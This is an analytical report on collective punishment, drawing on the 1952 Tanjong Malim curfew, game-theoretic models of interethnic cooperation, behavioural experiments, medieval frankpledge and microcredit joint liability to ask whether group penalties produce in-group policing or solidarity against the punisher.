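# Collective punishment: does it unite a group or make its members restrain each other?

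## What collective punishment is and why people use it

Collective punishment penalizes a whole group, or members the punisher picks without regard to guilt, for what one or a few members did. For example, teachers keep a class in over one pupil's prank, and governments embargo countries over the acts of their rulers. Selective punishment falls only on those the punisher believes committed the act. Defenders of collective punishment mostly expect the group's members to stop the next offender themselves, while critics mostly expect them to unite against the punisher.

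In the spring of 1952, politicians in London voiced both expectations about the punishment of a village in Malaya, where the British colonial government had been fighting Communist guerrillas since 1948. On 25 March, guerrillas ambushed a small party in the Tanjong Malim district and killed twelve people, including the assistant district officer and a public works engineer. General Sir Gerald Templer, the High Commissioner, responded by punishing everyone in Tanjong Malim. The colonial secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, told the House of Commons that residents had to stay indoors for 22 hours a day and could not leave the village, and that their weekly rice ration had been cut from about six and two-thirds pounds to four (Hansard, 1952).

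Lyttelton called the ambush the last of a long series, so the curfew was a response to more than one attack. Tras, another Malayan village, is a clearer case because its curfew followed a single attack. In October 1951, guerrillas ambushed and killed Sir Henry Gurney, Templer's predecessor as High Commissioner, and the authorities then put the villagers under a strict curfew that kept them from going out to work. According to BiblioAsia's *The Case of Tras New Village and the Assasination of Henry Gurney*, the guerrillas had been after weapons and attacked his car by accident.

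### What a villager can do

Suppose a man in Tanjong Malim knows that his neighbour's son took part in the ambush. He can do nothing, and stay indoors and eat less like everybody else. He can try to stop the son from going out again, by argument or by force. He can tell the police. He can hide the young man when the soldiers search the houses. Or he can follow him into the jungle and join the guerrillas.

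Restraining the young man and informing on him are both in-group policing, which is anything members do to identify, restrain, punish or hand over offenders from their own group. Joining him is a solidarity response, in which members, including the offender, side with one another against the punisher. Hiding him is concealment, which keeps the offence or the offender out of sight without stopping the conduct. A villager may hide someone out of loyalty, or only because he fears the guerrillas more than the curfew. The authorities will find it hard to tell these motives apart, or to tell a villager who is hiding something from one who knows nothing.

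The government wanted the villagers to inform, but doing so was dangerous. Woodrow Wyatt, a member of Parliament, objected that the village had never had adequate police protection and that guerrillas murdered people who gave information. Even The Spectator, which defended Templer, held in *A Crime and a Curfew* (1952) that most of the villagers were innocent and that those who had kept silent could plead that they would have been killed for speaking.

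Templer tried to reduce that danger. His officials gave every household a questionnaire about guerrilla activity, and soldiers collected the answers in sealed boxes. Time magazine reported that he opened the boxes himself. Because every household received a form, handing one in did not identify anyone as an informer. Some forms contained only insults. A few days later the police arrested 28 people in Tanjong Malim and a nearby village, and after 13 days Templer lifted the curfew. According to Hansard, Lyttelton told the Commons on 9 April that some arrests had resulted from what householders wrote.

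So some policing did take place, and a collective penalty helped the government arrest individuals, which is the start of selective punishment. How much the curfew contributed is unclear. The hunger and the sealed boxes came at the same time, and villagers might have filled in the forms without going hungry. Three weeks after the curfew ended, Lyttelton claimed only "useful information". In the same exchange in Hansard, another member, Sydney Silverman, insisted that collective repression had always increased resistance. Neither man offered figures. The British won the war, but Stubbs's *Debating the Malayan Emergency* shows that historians still dispute what turned it, so the victory does not settle whether the curfew worked.

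### Deterrence and revenge

People may punish others to change what they do next, which is deterrence, or to make them suffer for what they have already done, which is revenge. The Spectator relied on this distinction when it called the curfew a means to an operational end, not a "vindictive reprisal".

Lyttelton himself gave mixed reasons. In April he said that the object was "not punitive" and that the government wanted to keep spare rice from the guerrillas and show villagers it would not tolerate their accepting attacks while doing nothing to help. In December, according to Hansard, he told a member who asked about reprisals against Malayan villages that they were meant both to bring witnesses forward and to punish those who were "guilty of not coming forward". The first reason concerns future cooperation, while the second treats silence as an offence. On that view, the silent villager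 is no longer an innocent man suffering for somebody else's crime. Punishers often argue this way, but whether they are right depends partly on what the villagers knew, since a villager who knew nothing had no information to offer.

Deterrence, unlike revenge, also requires an assurance, a believable promise that those who comply will not be punished, because people who expect to suffer either way have no reason to comply.

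### Why punish the group and not the culprit

The simplest reason for collective punishment is that the punisher does not know who is guilty. A government that knew who had laid the ambush would arrest them. Some people in the village were feeding the guerrillas, but Templer did not know which ones. A punisher in that position can punish everyone, punish no one, or wait for better information.

The punisher's ignorance is not enough reason for a collective penalty, though. He must also believe that the group knows something he doesn't or can do something he can't. Lyttelton acknowledged this when he promised to confine such measures to places where the inhabitants were "demonstrably" helping the guerrillas. The argument for deterrence here depends mostly on that belief, which can be wrong in two ways. Members may not know who the offender is, or they may know but be unable to act, as Wyatt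 complained.

A third reason, which has little to do with information, is that punishers may see the members of a group as interchangeable. In April 2014 a few supporters of the football club Ajax threw fireworks onto the field during the Dutch cup final. The club had to pay a €70,000 fine, and the authorities barred all its supporters from matches between the two finalists for three years. *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* (Pereira and van Prooijen, 2018) starts from this case and asks whether people punish a group more readily when they see it as one unit. Psychologists call this quality entitativity, and a football team has much more of it than a queue at a bus stop.

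They ran three experiments. In one, 203 people online read about a summer camp where somebody had sprayed graffiti, broken windows and stolen from a shop. Some read that a single teenager had done it. Others read that two members of a group had done it, but nobody could tell which two. The group was made up either of strangers whom the organisers had put together at random or of friends from one sports team. In the laboratory, 62 students each watched an actor make an obscene gesture behind the experimenter's back. The actor was alone, with two apparent strangers, or with two friends in matching field-hockey sweaters. In the last experiment, 209 people online read about a student who had put plagiarised text into his group's assignment. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far the offender, or the whole group, deserved punishment.

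| Offence | Lone offender | Group of strangers | Close-knit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism (203 people) | 5.57 | 4.20 | 4.78 |
| Obscene gesture (62 people) | 2.52 | 1.71 | 2.46 |
| Plagiarism (209 people) | not tested | 4.33 | 4.78 |

Participants punished the close-knit group more in all three experiments. The difference was modest, between about half a point and three-quarters of a point, and in the laboratory it only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.050). The laboratory experiment is still the most informative of the three, because participants had seen exactly who made the gesture. They punished three friends in sweaters more harshly than three strangers, and not knowing the culprit cannot explain why.

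But each participant rated only one target, so none could choose between punishing the culprit and punishing the group. Participants also only said what they would support. The close-knit groups were always sports teammates, so a dislike of sporty young men could explain some of the difference.

### Retaliation against group-mates

Two experiments with real money come closer to showing how people behave. *Intergroup revenge* (Hugh-Jones and Leroch, 2017) divided 240 people at the University of Hamburg into colour-coded groups of four. The members of each group chatted while they answered a quiz, then played a game in pairs with members of other groups. Each pair shared a fund of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 50. The experimenters multiplied what was left by 1.5 and split it between the two players, so taking helped the taker and hurt the partner. After learning how much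 the first partner had taken, each player played again with someone else, from either the first partner's group or a neutral one.

The design separates a grudge against a group from a bad mood in general. The authors fitted this equation:

second take = α + β × (first partner's take) + γ × (same group) + δ × (same group × first partner's take)

"Same group" equals 1 if the new partner belongs to the old partner's group and 0 if not. The coefficient β measures a general tendency to pass harm on to anybody, and δ measures the extra reaction against the group-mate. The estimate for β was 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for δ and γ were 0.18 and about −4. Together, they imply that players took about 5 units more from the first partner's group-mate than from a neutral player if the first partner had taken all 50 units, and about 4 units less if he had taken nothing.

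Some of this effect reflected prediction rather than spite. A player who has just met one greedy member of the green group may expect the next one to be greedy too. When Hugh-Jones and Leroch accounted for such expectations, the effect shrank by about a third.

Their claim about fairness is less well supported. In twelve of the fifteen sessions one group received a bonus at random, and in the other three the bonus went to the group that won the quiz. Retaliation against group-mates occurred in eleven of the twelve random-bonus sessions and in none of the other three, and they conclude that it appears only when one group has an unfair advantage. But in their analysis of individual players, the estimate for the quiz-winner sessions was about as large as for the random-bonus sessions (0.20 against 0.19), though it was imprecise because it was based on only 48 players. Better evidence that fairness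 matters comes from within the random-bonus sessions, where players who thought the quiz unfair retaliated about two and a half times as strongly as those who thought it fair, though that difference too is only weakly significant.

Hugh-Jones, Ron and Zultan (2018), in *Humans reciprocate by discriminating against group peers*, used a breach of trust as the offence. Their 192 participants, in teams of four, played a game in which a sender could pass up to 150 tokens to a responder. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the responder decided how much to give back. Later each player divided 70 tokens between two other people, one of whom might be his old partner or one of that partner's teammates. Senders gave less to a responder who had returned little, and less to his teammates too. His teammates lost 54 cents for every dollar he lost.

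Responders, by contrast, punished a sender who had sent them little but left his teammates alone. The authors suggest that people blame the group only for a clear violation, and that a responder who keeps the money has clearly betrayed the sender's trust, while a sender who holds back may only be cautious. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the result for senders passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, but not by much. Discriminating also cost the players nothing.

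In both experiments the victim knew who had harmed him, and the group-mates had had no chance to prevent it. In the trust experiment, players whose share was cut learned who had cut it only after the game, so no player could use a cut to teach anyone a lesson. People still practised a mild form of collective punishment, even though the good reasons for it were missing. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly, whom Hugh-Jones and colleagues cite, calls the idea that any member of the offender's group is a suitable target "social substitutability" and regards it as a defining feature of war.

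Players in Hamburg who only watched a member of another group take from somebody else did not retaliate against that member's group. Pereira and van Prooijen's participants were also bystanders, and they did support punishing groups, but it is easier to support punishment on a questionnaire than in a decision about money. These studies therefore give little reason to expect that onlookers will readily join in.

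If the entitativity results hold outside the laboratory, collective punishment will be used most often against close-knit groups, whose members are probably both the best placed to police one another and the most willing to stand together.

### Whether it works and whether it is allowed

Wyatt told the Commons that the measures at Tanjong Malim recalled Fascist methods and would lose Britain the country. The law addresses only the first objection. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, reproduced in Infoplease's *Geneva Convention (IV)*, bans collective penalties and forbids punishing protected persons for offences they did not personally commit. Henckaerts (2025) explains in *Protecting civilians in good faith* that the Convention protects civilians in international armed conflict and occupation. But its term "protected persons" leaves out people in the hands of their own state,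 according to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Collective Punishment* lists other treaty articles that extend the ban, on the principle that only individuals can bear criminal responsibility.

A penalty can frighten people into restraining one another or unite them against whoever imposed it, whether or not it breaks that rule. The rest of this report covers only whether collective punishment works, first among people and then among AI systems.

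## The case for policing: Fearon and Laitin's model of peace between ethnic groups

The main theoretical argument that groups will restrain their own members comes from the political scientists Fearon and Laitin (1996), who wanted to explain peace. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, they observed that ethnic groups mostly live side by side without large-scale violence, although journalists and scholars gave the opposite impression. If old hatreds and group grievances were enough to cause violence, there would be far more of it.

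Members of neighbouring ethnic groups often have reason to quarrel. A trader may sell bad meat to a customer from the other group, or a customer may take goods on credit and disappear. The victim may know only that the cheat belonged to the other group, and there may be no court that both groups trust. So it is puzzling that people don't cheat outsiders all the time, and that their quarrels so rarely grow into riots. Fearon and Laitin argued that formal and informal institutions usually contain such disputes, and they used a game-theoretic model to show two ways this can happen.

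### The game

There are two groups, A and B, of equal size. In every round each person meets one other person at random. With probability p the partner is an outsider, and with probability 1 − p he comes from the same group. The two then play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each either cooperates or defects, meaning that he cheats. Larson, in *A Failure to Communicate*, a later extension of the model, writes one player's payoffs like this:

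| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −β |
| Player defects | α | 0 |

Both α and β are greater than 1. In any single round, a player therefore gets more by cheating, whether the partner cooperates (α rather than 1) or cheats (0 rather than −β). Two people who met only once, with nobody else to hear about it, would both cheat and get nothing. But the rounds continue indefinitely, and a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is below 1. A patient player has a δ close to 1.

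The model depends mostly on what people know about each other. Members of a group recognise one another and hear how each has behaved. They can see which group an outsider belongs to, but not who he is or what he has done before. Someone cheated by a member of group A is in much the same position as Templer at Tanjong Malim, who knew the village but not the men responsible. He can hold the offence against everyone in A, or leave the matter to A's members, who know who did it. Either response can be part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only his own.

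### The spiral equilibrium

Suppose everybody follows this rule: cooperate with outsiders until somebody cheats across the group line, and after that always cheat outsiders. Relations inside each group carry on as before. Someone who is thinking of cheating an outsider will gain α − 1 today. From the next round on, he will lose the payoff of 1 that he would have earned each time he met an outsider, which happens in a fraction p of rounds. Adding up those losses and discounting them gives pδ/(1 − δ), so he will refrain if

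α − 1 ≤ pδ/(1 − δ).

With α = 2, β = 2, p = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, cheating gains a player 1 unit and the breakdown costs him 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so he cooperates. If everybody reasons this way, nobody cheats and the threatened conflict never happens. The conflict need not last forever to deter cheating. Eight rounds of mutual cheating would cost him about 1.03, which is just enough, but seven rounds would be too few.

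The threat is weaker when groups have few dealings with each other, because they have little to lose from a quarrel. If people met outsiders in only one round in ten, they would lose 0.9 from the breakdown, which is less than they would gain by cheating.

### The in-group policing equilibrium

Here the offender's own group punishes him. If he cheats anybody, insider or outsider, his fellow members defect against him in the next round while he has to cooperate, so he gets −β from them instead of the usual 1. A member who fails to punish him commits an offence and is punished next. Members of the other group keep cooperating with everyone from group A, including the offender, whom they wouldn't recognise anyway.

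This works if two conditions hold. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating, and the offender has to prefer taking his punishment to fighting back. If he fought back he would save β now but face another round of punishment. With a penalty that lasts one round, the conditions are

α − 1 ≤ δ(1 − p)(1 + β) and β ≤ δ(1 − p)(1 + β).

The factor 1 − p appears because only insiders can punish him, and he may meet an outsider in the next round. With the same numbers as before, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16. That exceeds both the 1 unit he gains by cheating and the 2 units he would save by resisting. His fellow members have no reason to be lenient, because each earns 2 by exploiting him and would earn only 1 by cooperating.

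Policing works only if people deal mostly with their own group, which in this example means p must be below about 0.26. The spiral works only if they deal with the other group often enough, which means p must be above about 0.11. Between those values either can keep the peace, and the equations don't determine which one will. Permanent cheating between the groups is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by cooperating with people who are certain to cheat.

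### What happens after one offence

The two equilibria look identical from outside until somebody cheats, whether out of greed or by accident. The table shows only the losses that follow the offence, assuming groups of 100 people and the permanent version of the spiral.

| | Spiral | In-group policing |
|---|---|---|
| Who punishes | Both groups, each against all outsiders | The offender's own group |
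| Who loses | All 200 people | The offender |
| Expected total loss | 360 units | 1.44 units |

The 360 units come to 1.8 for each of 200 people. Under policing, the offender can expect to lose 2.16 units, but his punishers gain 0.72 of that.

Accidents make the spiral look worse by comparison. A trader whose cart has broken down looks much like a trader who never meant to deliver. With these numbers, about 40 of the 200 people meet an outsider in any round. If each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to cooperate by accident, somebody will set off a conflict about every 25 rounds. Even if each conflict lasted only eight rounds, the groups would spend roughly a quarter of their time in conflict. Frequent conflict also weakens the threat of ending cooperation, because people have less cooperation to lose.

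Bhavnani and Backer (1999), in *Localized Ethnic Conflict and Genocide*, describe the original results more cautiously. On their reading, Fearon and Laitin found that policing quickly confines a conflict while spirals escalate further, but that policing is only marginally more robust overall.

### Where collective punishment comes in

In Fearon and Laitin's model, collective punishment and self-policing belong to different equilibria, so the model does not straightforwardly support punishing groups to make them police themselves. In the policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence and trusts the offender's group to deal with it. In the spiral equilibrium, the victim's group punishes everyone in the offender's group, and neither group polices its own members for cheating outsiders. There, a would-be offender is deterred because he personally would lose 1.8 units if relations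 broke down.

That is still an argument for collective punishment, or at least for threatening it. A believable threat against the whole group can deter someone the punisher could never identify, and if it succeeds, nobody has to suffer. But it deters only people who share in the group's loss. Templer's curfew confined the villagers of Tanjong Malim, not the guerrillas in the jungle, so a guerrilla who cared little about the village had no such reason to stop.

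Adding collective punishment would do harm where a group already polices itself. Suppose the members of B began to cheat everyone from A whenever one of them committed an offence. The members of A would then do best to cheat B in return, and would have no good reason to punish one another for it. The retaliation would destroy the policing that had dealt with offenders in A.

Neither of Fearon and Laitin's two equilibria involves a conditional threat, in which B leaves A alone if A punishes its offender and retaliates against everyone in A if it doesn't. Someone who favours collective punishment could reasonably propose one, and law and lending both contain deliberate versions. The closest Fearon and Laitin come to it is their conclusion, as Bhavnani and Backer report it, that moderating institutions develop because violence is harmful. Fear of a spiral might then lead a group to start policing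 its own members, after which the other side could stop retaliating. The equations show that each equilibrium can last once people expect it, but not how a group gets from one to the other, and Bhavnani and Backer doubt that such institutions inevitably develop.

The model also leaves out loyalty. Its players care only about their own payoffs, so no one protects a cousin or resents an insult to his people. When a spiral starts, all the members of A turn against B, but each cheats only because he expects to be cheated, even if this might look like solidarity to an onlooker. The game cannot show whether punished people also feel drawn to one another.

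Finally, the two sides in the game are equals who gain from dealing with each other, so group B loses those gains when it retaliates. A colonial government that puts a village under curfew gives up much less, and it can keep punishing longer than any villager can hold out.

### Feuds and millets

Fearon and Laitin drew on historians and anthropologists to argue that both equilibria occur in practice. One source is Christopher Boehm's study of feuds in Montenegro, which resemble the spiral on a small scale. A victim's family could take revenge on other men of the killer's clan, so one quarrel put many uninvolved people in danger. That gave the parties a reason to settle early and a hothead's relatives a reason to hold him back. In the simple version of the spiral, everyone also has a reason to restrain others, since everyone loses when relations break down, but players have no way to do so.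 Real relatives can argue with a man or lock up his gun, so real feuds may mix the two mechanisms in a way the model does not.

They also drew on research into the Jewish communities of Ottoman Turkey. Under what historians call the millet system, the Ottoman government left Christians and Jews largely to their own religious leaders, who could discipline their members and answered to the government for them. A rabbi could find out which young man had caused trouble much more easily than an Ottoman official could, and policing in the model relies on this advantage. The example fits the model only loosely, because the game has no government, while the rabbi answered to one and would have had to worry about what it might do if he failed.

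We know from both examples that such arrangements have existed, but not how often they kept the peace or how much of the peace had other causes.

### When a group polices its members into violence

The most serious objection to the optimistic reading is that a group can use the same sanctions to make its members attack outsiders. According to Bhavnani and Backer, Fearon and Laitin acknowledged this danger but did not explain when it arises. Bhavnani and Backer tried to explain this, with Rwanda and Burundi in mind.

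In both Rwanda and Burundi, the ethnic group in power sometimes answered an attack with a local massacre and sometimes with genocide. In 1963–64 the Rwandan army responded to a raid by Tutsi exiles by killing 10,000 to 13,000 Tutsi. In 1994, after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane, the army and civilian militias killed 500,000 to 800,000. In Burundi the army killed about 20,000 Hutu in two localities after unrest there in 1988, whereas in 1972 the army and Tutsi civilians had killed 80,000 to 200,000 across the country. All four were extreme cases of collective punishment, because the killers mostly chose victims for their ethnicity and not for anything they had done.

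Bhavnani and Backer built a computer simulation to study why the scale of the violence varied so much. The simulated people differ in how readily they turn to violence, form their own beliefs about the other group, and hear messages about attacks. Members of the dominant group also face sanctions if they refuse to take part. The scale varied widely from run to run even under the default settings, and stronger sanctions against refusing produced more extensive violence. Communities that started with high trust between the groups tended to have intense violence that subsided quickly, while less trusting ones tended to have moderate violence that lasted longer.

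A simulation can't show that sanctions of this kind caused the killing in Rwanda. Even so, a group that is good at controlling its members can use that control for peace or violence. An outsider who wants the group to police its members has to hope that it regards the offence as wrong, or at least as too dangerous to repeat.

Bhavnani and Backer also object to the model's assumption that people know everything about their own group and nothing about individuals in the other, since the groups in Rwanda and Burundi lived intermingled. If a victim can recognise the man who cheated him, he can refuse to deal with that man and has less need of either equilibrium.

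### Groups of unequal size

The original game has two groups of the same size. *Social identity, cross-cutting cleavages, and explaining the breakdown of interethnic cooperation* (Wilson, 2015) extends it to any number of groups of any size.

Unequal group sizes make a large difference. In a town with 10 members of a minority and 90 of a majority, who all meet at random, a minority member meets an outsider about 91 percent of the time and a majority member about 10 percent. With the earlier numbers, a minority member would lose 8.2 units from a permanent breakdown and a majority member 0.9, while either would gain 1 from cheating. So the threat of a spiral would restrain the minority but not the majority. Policing has the opposite problem, because a minority offender would meet his own people so rarely that he would expect to lose only about 0.25 units from their punishment, while a majority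 offender would expect to lose 2.4.

Few minorities live like that. They tend to live, trade and marry among themselves, which makes it easier for them to punish one another. Bhavnani and Backer report that Fearon and Laitin expected small groups to be more likely than large ones to develop policing, which makes sense if members of a small group also know one another better.

Wilson also allows people to have several identities at once, and which one matters depends on the situation. Two men might quarrel as members of different tribes one day and as members of the same church the next. This complicates policing because it becomes unclear which group should deal with the offender.

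### Who hears about the offence

In the original game everybody in a group hears about every offence by a fellow member. Larson replaces this with a network in which news passes only between people who talk to each other. Let z be the probability that the next insider the offender meets has heard what he did. For a one-round penalty, the condition for deterring him becomes

α − 1 ≤ δ(1 − p)z(1 + β).

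If only half the group hears that a member cheated, the expected penalty is half as large. Anyone whose z (the share of the group that hears) is low enough will cheat, so the whole group can cooperate fully only if the penalty deters even the member with the lowest z.

More communication within a group does not necessarily deter cheating. Larson compares two groups of six people. The first has 11 links: five people all know one another, and the sixth knows only one of them. The second has six links, and everyone knows exactly two people. If news travels one link before the next round, the sixth man in the first group faces a 20 percent chance that a fellow member he meets will know of his offence against an outsider. In the second group, the chance is 40 percent for everyone. If cheating gained a player 0.5 units, with the other numbers as before, the expected penalty would be about 0.43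 for the sixth man in the first group, who would cheat, and 0.86 for anyone in the second.

Offences against outsiders are the hardest to police. When one member cheats another, both have friends in the group who hear about it. When a member cheats an outsider, the victim tells his own group, but in this version of the model no links connect the two groups. The offender's group learns of it only from the offender and the people he talks to. Larson assumes that everyone passes on news truthfully, including news of his own cheating. This convenient assumption rules out concealment, which is one of the main things a punisher has to worry about. If an offender and his family kept quiet, his group would not learn of the offence and could not punish him.

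Even with honest gossip, full cooperation may be impossible if some members are isolated enough. Most people then cooperate while a few keep cheating, mainly at the expense of outsiders. *Informal Governance with Incomplete Networks* (2017) applies the same reasoning to boomtowns on the American frontier, where settlers had to govern themselves, and also finds that people at the edge of a network can have strong enough incentives to keep cheating. An outsider who punished the whole group for this cheating would punish people who may not have known about it.

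Retaliation also depends on how well connected a group's members are. Larson (2016), in *Interethnic conflict and the potential dangers of cross-group ties*, finds that groups with sparse networks risk long exchanges of retaliation that denser groups would avoid. She also finds that some friendships between groups make peace less likely. Where the threat of coordinated retaliation keeps the peace, a poorly connected person is a safe target because his group will be slow to hear about an attack on him and avenge it. Outsiders normally can't tell who is poorly connected, but a friend in the other group may find out. Ties between the least connected members of each group are the most dangerous, which is a problem for peace programmes that try to build ties between groups.

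### Experimental evidence

Fieldwork gives some support to the model's assumption that people hear more about members of their own ethnic group. Larson and Lewis (2017), in *Ethnic Networks*, tracked word of mouth in two villages in rural Uganda, one ethnically homogeneous and one mixed, and found that information spread more widely in the homogeneous one. But the two villages may also have differed in many ways besides their ethnic make-up.

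The evidence on punishment is less favourable. *Nationalism and Social Sanctioning Across Ethnic Lines* (2017) reports an experiment with two ethnic groups on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. One player divided money with another, and a third could pay to punish the divider. If people police their own group, the third player should be especially willing to punish a divider from their own group. Kenyan players instead punished more when an outsider had treated a member of their group unfairly. In Tanzania, where national identity is stronger, ethnicity made no such difference. In both countries, most punishment was a response to unfair or unequal division, regardless of the players' ethnicity.

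Bartos and Levely (2018), in *Sanctioning and Trustworthiness across Ethnic Groups*, ran a trust game in Afghanistan, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. People were more trustworthy when a partner from another ethnic group could sanction them, but not when a partner from their own group could. This seems to count against policing, which requires people to respond to sanctions from their own group. But the test is indirect, because the sanction came from the partner in the game rather than from a fellow group member acting on an outsider's behalf.

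Neither game reproduces the long series of dealings within a group that makes the model's penalty so severe. The victim's group also cannot choose in either game between retaliating against everyone in the offender's group and leaving that group to punish him, the choice that distinguishes the model's two equilibria.

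## The case for policing: groups made answerable on purpose

Fearon and Laitin's model includes no authority over the two groups, but governments and lenders have often deliberately held whole groups responsible, hoping that members would control one another. In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that an authority may do best to punish a whole group, even if it blames only one member, when the others can find and control that person more easily than the authority can.

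Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, quotes Levinson's reason for punishing groups, which is that members are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals", and the threat of sanctions can motivate them to do so. This argument doesn't require anyone except the offender to be guilty, whereas Lyttelton called Malaya's silent villagers guilty.

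Suppose a man in a village of ten households can steal goods worth 2 shillings. The authorities identify only one thief in ten, so they would have to fine each one they catch more than 20 shillings to make theft unprofitable on average, and few thieves could pay that much. If they instead fine the village 10 shillings for every theft, or 1 shilling per household, they don't need to identify the thief. He still gains 1 shilling, but his nine neighbours lose 9 between them, so if they can stop him with 3 shillings' worth of watching and arguing, they save 6.

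If the neighbours don't stop him, though, nine innocent households are punished for every theft. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023) argues that the few articles on collective liability praise it for making members monitor one another, but mostly ignore its costs and rely on a mixed set of historical examples.

A fall in thefts wouldn't prove that the neighbours had done anything, either. Chapkovski points out that a person who cares about his group may restrain himself to spare the others a penalty. In that case, no in-group policing takes place.

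### Frankpledge

Medieval England had a system much like the imaginary village. Under frankpledge, which took shape by the early twelfth century and declined in the fourteenth, most men over twelve had to belong to a tithing, a group of about ten men, or in some places a whole village, whose members stood surety for one another. If one of them was accused of a crime, the others had to bring him to court and were fined if they failed. Sheriffs, and later many local lords, held regular inspections called views of frankpledge to check that every man who should belong to a tithing did.

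The system suited a king with few officials, because a man's neighbours were more likely than the sheriff to know where he slept and which cousin might hide him.

Frankpledge also included a conditional threat, which Fearon and Laitin's two equilibria lack. A tithing that produced its accused member owed nothing, so its members knew they could avoid punishment by complying. The people of Tanjong Malim had much less assurance, because a household that filled in Templer's form honestly stayed under curfew with everybody else until he lifted it.

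It is harder to say how well frankpledge worked. Court rolls record many fines on tithings whose man had run away, so courts did enforce the penalty, but the rolls don't show how many crimes neighbours prevented or hid. Some tithings may have preferred to let a friend escape and split the fine. The duty was also mainly to deliver a suspect after the crime, which is only one part of policing. Some northern and border counties never had the system, but they differed from the rest of England in so many other ways that a comparison would prove little.

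*Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* concludes that the Athenians saw collective penalties mainly as a way to deter people. But it finds that delegated policing, in which the city leaves members of a group to watch and punish each other, explains only a small subset of these penalties.

### Who does the restraining

The neighbours in the example would together be 6 shillings better off if they stopped the thief, but that doesn't mean any of them will. Stopping him takes 3 shillings' worth of trouble, and each household saves only 1 shilling if he stops. They could share the work at a third of a shilling each, and all would be better off. But each would be better off still if the other eight did it.

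The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn built formal models of this problem in 1988 and 1990, which Oliver (1993) reviewed and partly recalculated in *Formal Models of Collective Action*. In Heckathorn's models, an outside authority sets a rule and punishes the whole group if any member breaks it. Without that penalty, every member would prefer to break the rule, and doing so would not harm the others. The penalty gives each member a reason to care what the others do.

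It also creates a second problem of cooperation. Obeying the rule benefits the whole group, and so does making somebody else obey it. Oliver explains that someone has to provide any reward or punishment that makes people contribute, and that everyone gains from it whether or not they helped. Economists call the temptation to leave such work to others free riding.

Heckathorn found that groups can get past this difficulty through what he called hypocritical compliance, in which a member presses the others to obey while continuing to break the rule himself. If a teacher will keep a class in when anyone talks, a pupil who wants to whisper to his friend still gains if everybody else is quiet, and glaring at them takes little effort. If enough pupils do this, the pressure on each of them may become strong enough to silence the whole class, including those who wanted to whisper. In many of Heckathorn's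 groups, labour stays divided between members who obey the authority and members who take on the burden of making them obey.

So a group can behave well even when most of its members have no wish to, and in a group that polices itself, some of the members who enforce the rules may also break them.

In Heckathorn's 1988 analysis, compliance is more stable when the outside penalty is stronger, when controlling one another takes members less effort, and when they have more actual control over each other's conduct. He also argued that very small groups do best. Oliver reworked his equations and got the same results, but found that the best group size rises as the risk of a detected offence falls, especially when that risk is below 0.1.

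A simplified calculation, which is not Heckathorn's own, suggests why size and detection are connected. Suppose each of n members breaks the rule with probability d, the authority detects each offence with probability r, and a single detected offence costs every member L. A member who completely prevents one other person from offending reduces his own expected loss by

L × rd × (1 − rd)^(n − 1).

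The last term is the chance that nobody else triggers the penalty anyway. Let L be 10 and d be 0.1.

| Chance of detection (r) | Gain in a group of 5 | Gain in a group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.061 |

If the authority detects every offence, controlling one person gains a member of the large group almost nothing, because someone else will almost certainly trigger the penalty. If it detects one offence in ten, this gain falls in the small group but rises about tenfold in the large one, so the two groups no longer differ much. A punisher who holds thousands of people answerable for every offence any of them commits gives each of them very little reason to stop one neighbour.

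### Compliance or opposition

Members can use their influence over each other to enforce the authority's rule, but they can also use it against the authority. The villagers who could shame a thief into stopping could also shame anyone who talks to the sheriff. In Heckathorn's 1990 model, everybody starts out breaking the rule, and members choose whether to press one another to comply or to rebel. The group ends up compliant, rebellious or indifferent, depending on how strong the penalty is, how cohesive the group is, and how the authority mixes individual and collective penalties.

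Whether a group complies depends on how compliance compares with its best alternative, which may be to resist or to put up with the penalty. Suppose that obeying a rule costs each household 4 shillings a year, and that organised resistance, which would stop the fines altogether, costs 3. If fines for disobedience come to 2 shillings a year, the households will pay them and keep disobeying. If the authority raises the fines to 6, obeying becomes cheaper than paying, but resistance is cheaper than either. The heavier penalty has then turned a passive group into a rebellious one without ever making compliance the cheapest option. To get compliance, the authority would have to make obedience cheaper or resistance more expensive.

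The households would also face a free-rider problem in organising resistance, since each would like the others to confront the fine collector. In these models, group cohesion therefore makes it easier for members to enforce whichever norm they have settled on, without favouring one outcome.

*Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* reaches a similar conclusion about rewards. Its computer simulations give group members individual incentives to contribute to a common good, and vary how much members must compete for those incentives. Peer pressure supports the incentives under many conditions but works against them under others.

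These models show that a collective penalty can produce a norm of compliance or a norm of opposition even among people who care only about their own interests, so opposition doesn't require anger or group loyalty. The models don't predict what any particular group will do. Oliver notes that Heckathorn's 1990 paper offers few general results about groups and relies largely on numerical examples.

### Borrowers who answer for each other's debts

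The best-controlled evidence on whether group penalties make members police each other comes from microcredit, the practice of making small loans to poor people with no property to offer as security. Under joint liability, which the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made famous, borrowers join a group and must cover the debts of any member who doesn't pay.

Economists expect this to help in several ways. Borrowers should keep unreliable neighbours out of the group, check that a member spends her loan on her business, find out whether someone who says she can't pay is telling the truth, and put pressure on someone who can pay but won't. All but the first are policing. The first is selection, which would improve repayment even if members never thought about each other's loans afterwards. So a lender can't learn much about policing by comparing its joint-liability borrowers with other lenders' customers.

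Joint liability could also reduce repayment. Giné and Karlan (2009), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, describe a model by the economists Besley and Coate in which a borrower can afford her own debt but not her share of everyone else's. If the group is going to default, the bank will refuse her further loans even if she repays her own debt, so she may as well keep her money. Other borrowers may stop paying because they expect their friends to cover for them.

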